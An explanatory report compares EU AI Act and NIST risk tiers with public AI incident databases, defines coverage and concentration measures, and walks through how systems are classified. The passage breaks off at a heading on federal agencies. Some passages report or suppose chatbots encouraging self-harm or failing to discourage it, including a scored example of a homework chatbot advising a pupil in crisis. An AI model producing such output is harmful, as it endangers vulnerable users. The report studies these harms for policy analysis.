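# Do risk tiers for AI deployments track where harms occur?

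## What are risk tiers and incident databases, and what would a match between them look like?

A risk tier is a class of AI systems or uses that carries its own legal or organisational duties. The best-known tiers are those of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation. The Act prohibits a few uses of AI and attaches heavy duties to a longer list of "high-risk" ones. These two classes are the strict tiers. All other systems sit in the lower tiers. Some, often called "limited risk", carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The rest, often called "minimal risk", have no mandatory duties.

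An AI incident database records events in which an AI system played a part in harm or, in some databases, near harm. Several are public, and researchers use them as the closest thing AI has to accident statistics. If lawmakers drew the tiers well, systems in the strict tiers should appear in these records. That could mean that they appear in most of the records, or only that they appear more often than expected given how many of them are in use. A set of tiers can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

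### Why regulators sort uses into tiers

A company that has to document, test and monitor an AI system pays people to do that work, and its regulator pays people to check it. If the same duties applied to a spam filter and to software that ranks job applicants, much of that money would be spent where little can go wrong. Lawmakers therefore aim the duties at the uses they expect to do the most harm.

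Older safety regimes limit their workload in a similar way. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) point out in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that US aviation operators must always report an "accident", an event that involves injury, death or enough damage. Reporting a lesser "incident" is voluntary unless an authority demands it. They add a reason for such limits from their own work on an incident database, where every record takes an editor's time and prompts further investigation, so handling each event by hand would soon overwhelm the staff.

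Aviation sorts events after they happen, though, while use-based AI tiers sort systems beforehand. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI risk, the probability of a bad event beforehand, from AI harm, a setback that somebody has suffered. Comparing tiers with incident records therefore tests judgements of risk against documented harm, but imperfectly, because the duties attached to a tier are meant to reduce harm. If those duties work, high-risk systems will cause fewer incidents than they otherwise would have, and a prohibition that everyone obeyed would leave its class with none. A low count in the strict tiers could therefore mean either that the rules worked or that they were unnecessary.

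### Providers, deployers and purposes

The provider develops an AI system or places it on the market. The deployer uses it under its own authority. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and the firm that built the tool is its provider.

Incident records do not always use terms such as "deployer" in their legal sense. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that relies on outside contributors, has a "deployer" field. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) allows editors to list ordinary users, attackers and campaign operators in that field, as well as companies. Under the AI Act, a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) encountered this difference in *Whose Risks Count?* when they linked incidents to companies' financial filings. The AIID had listed hackers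 who exploited a Meta AI system as deployers alongside Meta itself. They assigned the roles afresh under the Act's definitions instead of using the database's labels.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider states in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. A use-based tier depends on that purpose, not on what the underlying model can do. This works reasonably well for a credit-scoring tool but less well for a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into many products.

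The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists a case in which a fraudster in the United Kingdom used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid, hoping to move the share price. Forgery is not part of ChatGPT's intended purpose. The entry's industry label, "financial and insurance services", describes the setting of the fraud rather than what the provider built the product for. A researcher who inferred the risk tier from that label could easily choose the wrong one.

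### Incident, hazard and near miss

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) states that there was no consensus on what an AI "incident" is as of July 2025. Its working definition includes both harm events and near misses, which could have ended in harm but did not.

The AIID defines an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system had a role. Atherton and McGregor explain "near harm" with a robot. If the robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event counts, because something outside the system prevented the injury. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard prevented the injury. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024)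 cites a real example, the record of Uber's autonomous cars running red lights.

The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Anything that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". A hazard is a much looser idea than a near miss, since nothing need have happened yet. AIM's hazards for 10 November 2026 include a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. The AIID's editors would normally leave a forecast out of their incidents, but they keep a separate class of "issues" for harm that has yet to occur. Paeth and colleagues planned to align that class with the OECD's hazards.

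The AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", which requires realised harm and excludes near misses (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents to national authorities. Nobody has to publish or pool the reports (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*), so outsiders comparing tiers with harm have to work from the public databases.

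### The three main public databases

The AIID opened to the public in November 2020. People send in reports, and human editors decide what becomes an incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026, of which 4,932 came from a small group of 123 named people. Most submissions are news articles, but some are academic papers, legal filings or social media posts. Most contributors pass on something they happened to read.

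An editor then checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To check causation, the editor uses a "but-for" test, judging whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A chatbot error that nobody relied on fails the check for harm.

By mid-November 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828, though the true total is somewhat lower because editors merge duplicates. A rise in these numbers is a poor guide to growth in harm. Atherton (2026) reports that 148 were added between May and July, bringing the numbering to 1618, and that some of these came from a review of old press coverage.

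AIM adds entries without human editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. OpenAI language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and write the titles, summaries and labels. The same page says this produces around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The growth of the total during 2026 fits the higher figure better.

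That total stood at about 18,935 in November 2026, more than ten times the size of the AIID. The comparison overstates AIM's coverage of incidents because its total includes hazards and repeat entries for the same event. When Mengesha and colleagues looked in the spring, 5,312 of its 14,530 entries were hazards. AIM also gathers articles on an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or a long feature months later can become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases remained.

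The third database, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became an open public-interest resource, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can propose an entry through an online form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check each proposal against a user guide. The repository covers sudden public events that cause or could cause harm, as well as controversies. AIAAIC says on the form that it is particularly interested in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash.

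All three databases draw mainly on news reports, as *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) observes, so they are not independent sources, and they share the press's bias toward dramatic events. Allmendinger and colleagues give the best estimate of their combined size. They screened AIM's entries for actual harm, merged duplicates across the databases, and counted an event and any later lawsuits as one incident. That left 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM. The AIID's own numbering implies that over a thousand of the 2,872 appear in AIAAIC but not in the AIID.

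None of these databases labels incidents by risk tier. The AIID's core fields are developer, deployer, harmed party and system. AIM's labels include industry, harm type and affected groups. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists AIAAIC's fields as risk, harm, sector, system and governance. So someone has to read each record and decide which tier the system would have belonged to.

What counts as one incident is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm from a single model when it is spread over many people. McGregor and colleagues proposed grouping repeat events as "variants" of a known incident if the system, causes and harms are much the same. They had language models and image generators in mind, which can produce thousands of similar failures. Grouping keeps the workload manageable, but a widely used chatbot in the lower tiers may then appear as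 one record even if it harmed hundreds of people, which makes the strict tiers' share of incidents look larger than it is.

### Coverage and concentration

Let $N$ be the number of deployed AI systems and $N_s$ the number of those in the strict tiers. Let $I$ be the number of recorded incidents and $I_s$ the number that involve strict-tier systems. Then:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{I_s}{I} \qquad\qquad \text{concentration} = \frac{I_s / I}{N_s / N}$$

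Coverage is the share of recorded incidents that involve systems in the strict tiers. Concentration is coverage divided by the strict tiers' share of all systems. A concentration above 1 means that systems in the strict tiers have more recorded incidents per system than systems in general. Choosing the strict-tier systems at random would give a concentration of about 1.

Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

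| | Strict tiers | Lower tiers | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed systems | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Recorded incidents | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Incidents per 100 systems | 15 | 3.9 | 5 |

Coverage is 15 out of 50, or 30%. The strict tiers hold 10% of the systems, so concentration is 0.30 divided by 0.10, which is 3. A strict-tier system is three times as likely to appear in an incident as the average system, and almost four times as likely as a lower-tier one. The tiers therefore match the incidents in direction, but 70% of the incidents fall outside the strict tiers.

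Concentration shows whether systems in the strict tiers are more dangerous, on average, than the rest. This matters to a provider who wants to know why its product carries duties that another's does not. Coverage shows whether most of the harm falls inside the strict tiers, which matters more to the people who get hurt. In the example, systems in the strict tiers are more dangerous on average, but most of the harm falls outside those tiers, so the two questions need separate answers.

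Coverage equals concentration multiplied by the strict tiers' share of systems. If that share is 10%, concentration must exceed 5 for the strict tiers to hold most of the incidents. It cannot exceed 10, the value for a perfect match in which every incident involved a strict-tier system. Coverage alone is easy to inflate. A legislature could raise it to 100% by putting all 1,000 systems in the strict tiers, but concentration would drop to 1 and the tiers would no longer direct effort toward particular systems.

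Both measures treat all incidents as equal, which they plainly are not. Two neighbouring AIID records from November 2026 show the range. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 is a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan and injured nobody. Severity-weighted coverage deals with this by giving each incident $i$ a weight $w_i$:

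$$\text{severity-weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{strict}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i} w_i}$$

Suppose that 6 of the 15 strict-tier incidents in the invented example were grave, as were 5 of the other 35. If a grave incident has a weight of 10 and any other has a weight of 1, the strict tiers account for 69 points out of 149, or 46%. If a grave incident has a weight of 100, they account for 53%. Whether most of the harm falls in the strict tiers depends on the weights the analyst chooses, so a weighted figure is of little use unless the analyst also reports the weights.

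Concentration is harder to measure because the databases don't contain $N$. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report an event, how widely the system is used, and how often each use does harm. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. Coverage doesn't require $N$, but it still assumes that incidents in every tier are about equally likely to be recorded.

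Even with a full register of systems, an analyst would have to choose between counting systems and measuring how much they are used. A chatbot with a billion users and a screening tool at a single employer each count as one system. If the 900 lower-tier systems in the example accounted for 99% of all use, concentration would be 30 when measured by use, instead of 3 when measured by number of systems, while coverage would still be 30%.

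## How does the EU AI Act decide a system's tier?

To measure coverage, an analyst must work out where each recorded system would fall under the AI Act, whose rules form a sequence. Article 5 prohibits some practices. Article 6 classifies other systems as high-risk by either of two routes. Article 50 imposes transparency duties on certain systems, whether or not they are high-risk. The Act imposes almost no duties on systems that meet none of these tests.

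The Act assigns no tier to AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, or to AI built solely for scientific research. Both are exempt from the Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text. An analyst therefore has to exclude an incident with a military drone or report it separately.

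### Prohibited practices

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. They include social scoring, predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, scraping face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading emotions at work or in schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026.

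Most of these bans depend on what somebody builds or uses the system to do, but two can also depend on its effects. One covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply if the system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot designed as harmless entertainment could therefore be prohibited because of its effect on a lonely teenager. An authority would still have a lot to prove, namely that the system exploited the teenager's age and materially changed their behaviour, and that significant harm followed or was likely.

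### The product route to high risk

Annex I of the Act lists about 20 EU laws on products such as toys, cars and medical devices. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as one example.

Lawmakers changed the meaning of "safety component" in 2026 because the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk, according to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The consequences of failure can therefore determine a system's tier, whatever purpose the provider intended.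 Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, an AI feature that slows a machine down to save energy would normally fall outside the definition, but not if a fault in it could injure the operator.

The AI Act itself imposes few requirements on some high-risk systems. Article 2 exempts systems covered by the product laws in Section B of Annex I, which include those on motor vehicles, from most of the Act and leaves the requirements to the sector's own rules. A system in a self-driving car can therefore be classified as high-risk under the Act but have its requirements set by vehicle law. Analysts need to say whether they count such cases in the strict tiers.

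### The use route to high risk

Article 6(2) covers software that need not belong to any regulated product. It refers to Annex III, which lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

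Annex III exhaustively lists the high-risk uses within each of these areas, so working in an area is not enough to make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate how narrow some of these uses are. Software that rates creditworthiness is high-risk if it rates people, but not if it rates only companies. An accounting firm's tool for detecting money laundering falls outside the law-enforcement uses because the firm runs it to meet its own legal obligations, not on behalf of the police.

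Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the class. The Commission's test is whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and a reviewer does not change the purpose. Article 6(3) does, however, let a provider exempt a system that falls under a listed use if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
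- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as odd results in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating application files.

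The exemption for procedural tasks does not cover systems that make judgements. A tool that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot. A provider also cannot qualify for the exemption by splitting one decision-making system into several harmless-looking parts, because the European Commission would classify the parts together. It would do the same with a group of linked AI agents.

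An Annex III system that profiles people cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Many Annex III uses consist of profiling, so this rule removes a large part of what the exemption might otherwise cover.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the duties. On the Commission's reading, meeting one of the four conditions is enough even if some risk remains, so the provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low.

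### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 sets transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people, generate synthetic content, recognise emotions or categorise people by their biometric data. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the Commission published guidelines on them (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

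Many summaries of the Act, including the Commission's own web page, call this class "limited risk", a term the law does not use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept current by its research service, traces the phrase to the Commission's 2021 proposal and labels the same level "transparency risks" in its diagram.

A system can also have both "limited risk" and "high-risk" duties, although the names suggest that one tier is below the other. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the Act's rules into an online questionnaire and had to allow for this overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers has the high-risk duties and must also disclose that it is a machine. Measures of coverage should count such a system in the strict tiers.

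All other systems are "minimal risk". According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for these systems. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but that duty applies to every tier, and lawmakers weakened it in 2026.

The boundary between "limited" and "minimal" risk is hard to apply. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well AI systems assign risk levels to written scenarios, reports that a scenario can fall into either tier depending on the keywords. This has little effect on measurements of coverage, because both are lower tiers.

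### Why intended purpose decides the outcome

The effects-based rules described above are exceptions. For the uses in Annex III, the tier depends on the intended purpose that the provider states. If that purpose is not on the list, the system cannot be high-risk by this route. The provider gets a definite answer because it has to classify the system before putting it on the market, but at that point nobody knows how people will actually use the product.

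The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that falls outside a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. Misuse becomes relevant only once a system is high-risk, when Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of such misuse along with those of proper use. Providers in the lower tiers have no such duty, however easy the misuse is to foresee. The new ban on sexual deepfakes is an exception, since it takes foreseeable misuse into account.

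Suppose a company sells a chatbot for writing advertisements and knows that some customers ask it about doses of medicine. Those questions do not make the chatbot high-risk, because the company never offered it for that purpose. Because the chatbot is not high-risk, Article 9 does not require the company to examine what happens when people ask.

A system's tier can change after it has been sold. If another company changes the purpose of a lower-tier system in a way that makes it high-risk, Article 25 gives that company the duties of a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this rule. It is still unclear whether a manager who asks a general chatbot to rank CVs has changed the chatbot's purpose in the legal sense or only misused it.

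Because a system's tier depends heavily on the provider's own description, a vague description is hard to check. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends that providers state the intended purpose in more precise and testable terms, including for generative systems.

### One model in four products

A company could build four products on the same language model. The products would differ only in their stated purpose and surrounding software.

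| Product | Rule that decides | Tier | What would change the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening for employers | Annex III, recruitment | High-risk | Limiting it to organising CVs for search |
| Customer service for a shop | Article 50, direct interaction | Lower | Using it to decide who can get credit |
| Homework help | Article 50, direct interaction | Lower | Using its assessments to set grades |
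| Companionship | Article 50, direct interaction | Lower | Inferring emotions from the user's voice |

The CV screener is easy to classify because the Commission's web page lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final decision. The Article 6(3) exemptions do not cover a product that ranks applicants, because ranking them on their personal qualities is profiling. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says a simpler tool that only organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it could be exempt.

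Customer service does not appear in Annex III. The closest example in the draft guidelines is a university chatbot that answers questions about admission requirements. It is not high-risk because it gives general information and does not influence who gets in. The shop's chatbot is also not high-risk as long as it answers questions about deliveries and refunds.

For homework help, the European Commission treats assessment that leads to a grade or qualification as high-risk, but not feedback that helps a pupil improve. Tutoring systems that give personal feedback are in the lower tiers, and so are tools that pupils use voluntarily, unless they lead to a recognised certificate. But a learning assistant becomes high-risk if its end-of-unit reports help the teacher decide on grades. The classification protects the pupil's academic record and does not depend on what the tutor might tell a pupil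 who confides in it.

The companion's tier depends on whether it counts as an emotion recognition system, which the Act defines as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Under the draft guidelines, voice, facial expressions and typing rhythm are sources of biometric data, but the content of typed text is not. A companion that tracks a user's mood through the words of their messages therefore stays in the lower tiers. If the company adds a voice mode that infers sadness from the user's tone, the product becomes high-risk, even though the user may confide the same things in either mode.

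### What paragraph 12 would change for general chatbots

Each of the four products has one stated purpose. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can do all four jobs, and its provider advertises it for a wide range of tasks. The Commission addresses such systems in paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines.

If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then count as high-risk, particularly if its capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The Commission would look at everything the provider publishes, from the terms of service to the advertising. A clause that forbids using the product for recruitment would not be enough if the provider's own examples showed it ranking candidates.

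The provider of a general chatbot would have two options, one of which is to accept the high-risk class and its full set of duties, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and monitoring after release. The exemptions in Article 6(3) would probably not apply, since a general assistant is hard to describe as intended only for narrow or preparatory tasks. Article 9 would also require the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. If a chatbot became high-risk because employers might use it for recruitment, its provider would therefore have to assess its conversations with teenagers too.

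The provider's other option is to exclude every Annex III use, clearly and in all its materials. This would be far cheaper and would not affect homework help or companionship, which the provider could keep advertising because they are not high-risk uses. Wilson Sonsini already advises companies to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they intend to sell a high-risk system. If most providers followed that advice, paragraph 12 would affect the wording of their documents much more than the tiers of their systems.

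The choice would greatly affect coverage. In the invented example of 1,000 systems and 50 incidents, the strict tiers held 100 systems and 15 incidents. Suppose three of the lower-tier systems are general chatbots that account for 20 of the other 35 incidents. If their providers accept the high-risk class, coverage rises from 30% to 70% and concentration from 3 to about 6.8. If the providers write careful exclusions instead, the chatbots and the harm are the same, but the figures stay at 30% and 3.

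Paragraph 12 may also conflict with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use that the provider has *specified*. A provider that never mentions recruitment has arguably not specified it. The Commission separates foreseeable misuse from intended purpose in paragraph 10, but in paragraph 12 it uses what is "reasonably foreseeable" to widen the intended purpose of general systems. The two paragraphs are consistent if a use only becomes misuse once the provider has ruled it out. A provider that leaves its product open to every use would then be responsible for the ones it could foresee. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

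The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026, so paragraph 12 could still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline of 2 February. According to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, the public consultation ended on 23 July, with formal adoption to follow. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

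### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months for Annex III and by a year for Annex I.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition, and the marking of synthetic content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
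| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

Sources disagree about when lawmakers adopted the postponement. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but the European Union's Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July. The Journal also records that the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and that the Council, which represents the member states, made its decision on 29 June. The Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

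The delay was partly due to missing technical standards and late guidelines. Providers can use the standards to show that they comply, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

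The postponement makes incident records easier to interpret in one respect. A low incident count in the strict tiers could mean that the duties had worked. But the Act's high-risk duties do not bind anyone until December 2027, so they can explain little of a low count in that class before then. Some companies may have prepared early, and older laws on medical devices and data protection already apply to some of the same systems. Still, the present record mostly shows how much harm high-risk systems do without the Act's high-risk duties.

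### How well practitioners can apply the rules

Since providers classify their own systems, the tiers work only if the people who build AI can apply the rules. Schnitzer and colleagues tested this with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first phase, the researchers watched 11 of them classify a real AI project with an online questionnaire. In the second, the other 67 used it on their own while the software logged their clicks.

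In the first phase, participants had trouble with basic terms, including "AI system" and "safety component". The second term has a different meaning in EU machinery law, which could mislead anyone who knows it from there. When considering the prohibited practices, several participants misclassified their system because they thought about how somebody might misuse it, whereas the Act assigns most tiers by what a system is for. Only half of the participants who gave feedback felt confident about classifying a system with the tool's help.

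In the second phase, 21 of the 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the Annex I question, which asks whether a product law covers the system and requires an outside assessment. Answering it takes detailed knowledge of up to 20 separate laws.

These numbers measure how difficult people found the task, not how often they got it wrong. The researchers saw misclassifications but did not publish an error rate. All the participants worked for one industrial company, and few of the first-phase projects were obvious Annex III products. They also took part before the Commission published its guidance on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, and before the draft guidelines of 2026. Users opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other help, so the many examples in the draft guidelines may make the task easier.

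More examples will not help as much with open-ended products. Participants struggled when their systems had a broad range of functions or were still under development, because they could not say what the systems were for. Analysts who classify incidents have the same problem with less information, because they usually start from a news story. News stories seldom quote the provider's instructions or technical documentation, which determine the tier.

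## How do the NIST framework and other US rules rank AI uses?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Unlike the EU AI Act, the framework has no fixed tiers. Each organisation decides how much risk it will accept, which NIST calls its risk tolerance, and ranks its own risks accordingly. Two companies could both apply the framework correctly to the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions about how urgent its risks are.

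Some US rules define a class of AI uses and attach specific duties to it. A White House memorandum does this for federal agencies, and a Colorado law does it for companies that use software to make important decisions about people.

### How the framework produces a ranking

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. An organisation sets its general policies under a function called Govern. It then ranks the risks of a particular system in three steps.

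In the Map step, the organisation writes down the system's intended purpose, users and setting, along with its own risk tolerance. It then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. NIST names public incident reports as one source for these estimates, along with expected use, past uses of similar systems and feedback from outsiders. It also expects organisations to anticipate risks from uses beyond the intended one. The step ends with a first decision on whether to go ahead with the system.

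In the Measure step, the organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it has listed, starting with the most significant. It records any risk it cannot measure, because that risk may still be high. In the Manage step, it decides which risks to treat first, based on impact, likelihood and available resources. It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a high-priority risk.

Mistakes in the Map step affect the later steps. If an organisation doesn't list a harm, it won't measure or treat that harm until it finds it by monitoring the system after release.

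NIST limits this discretion in a few places. It gives the most urgent priority to risks of death or serious injury. It also says that if severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks. But NIST accepts that a system found to be low-risk in its context may get a lower priority, so the priority depends heavily on how the organisation describes that context.

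### The twelve risks of generative AI

In July 2024 NIST published a companion document for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile. It describes twelve risks:

- **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- **Confabulation:** false statements presented with confidence
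- **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** includes recommendations to self-harm
- **Data privacy:** leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about it
- **Environmental impacts:** mainly from the energy that models use
- **Harmful bias or homogenization:** discrimination, uneven performance between groups and overly uniform output
- **Human-AI configuration:** over-reliance on a system or emotional entanglement with it
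- **Information integrity:** misinformation and deliberate disinformation
- **Information security:** help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself
- **Intellectual property:** copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets
- **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** includes sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery
- **Value chain and component integration:** third-party data or software that nobody has properly vetted

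The order in which NIST lists the risks is not a ranking. NIST suggests factors for organisations to consider when defining their own risk tiers, including malicious use, harm to public safety and psychological effects such as emotional entanglement. It labels each suggested action with the risks it addresses, but the action on defining tiers lacks the "Human-AI configuration" label, so a company searching by that label would miss the advice to consider emotional entanglement.

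The profile covers only risks for which NIST saw evidence in mid-2024. Its suggested actions mostly concern governance, the origin of content, testing before release and incident disclosure. The profile therefore contains much more advice on tracing a synthetic image than on handling a conversation with a distressed user.

The 2023 framework was still current in August 2026, when NIST said a revision was in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Removing the same references from the profile would probably affect the entries on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias, but would not obviously affect those on self-harm or emotional entanglement.

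NIST has also been preparing profiles for particular fields. It planned a January 2026 workshop on a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile, and in April it published a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. Neither profile revises the framework itself.

### Ranking the risks of a homework chatbot

The NIST framework has no list of uses to compare with incidents, so its coverage cannot be calculated. A fairer test is whether a careful organisation that followed the framework would have ranked a harmful use as high risk before it hurt anyone.

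Suppose a company offers a general chatbot to schools for homework help. NIST prescribes no scoring scale, so the company scores each harm from 1 to 5 for its likelihood of affecting a given pupil in a school year and from 1 to 5 for severity, then multiplies the two. The scores below are invented.

| Possible harm | Likelihood | Magnitude | Score | Arises from the stated use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
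| Pupil learns something false | 5 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Pupil relies on the chatbot and learns less | 4 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Service leaks a pupil's personal data | 2 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Pupil becomes emotionally dependent on the chatbot | 2 | 4 | 8 | No |
| Pupil in crisis receives advice that encourages self-harm | 1 | 5 | 5 | No |

If the company considers only the stated use, it lists only the first three harms. It ranks false answers highest, so it spends most of its safety budget on accuracy. None of the listed harms could kill anyone, so the company could reasonably call the product low-risk.

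If the company includes foreseeable uses, it adds the last two, which it could anticipate without hindsight. In the profile, NIST suggests planning for foreseeable misuse and "off-label" use, meaning use for an unintended purpose. NIST also mentions studies in which people disclosed mental health problems to chatbots and, when in distress, reacted badly to unhelpful answers.

Even then, the self-harm case scores lowest of the five because it is rare, so a company that sorts by score alone would put it last. It ranks first only if the company also applies NIST's rule that risks of death or serious injury come first.

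The company's choice of unit for likelihood matters too. Suppose one conversation in a million ends with advice that encourages self-harm, and the service handles three million conversations a year. The expected number of such conversations is three, and the probability of at least one is:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.95$$

The event is very unlikely for any one pupil but close to certain for the company. NIST does not specify which likelihood to use, so a company that wants a low ranking can choose the likelihood for a single pupil.

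A high ranking would lead to different work. The profile suggests involving users in tests that cover crisis situations, and setting up warning systems that detect when people are using a model in a new domain where earlier assumptions may no longer hold. For a homework chatbot, such a warning system could check how many conversations are about homework.

A careful company would probably have ranked the harmful use highly, but the framework doesn't deserve too much credit for that, because its twelve risks are so broad that almost any incident fits at least one. A less careful company could have missed the harmful use and still claimed to follow the framework. The framework is voluntary, so no regulator checks the ranking.

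### "High-impact AI" in federal agencies

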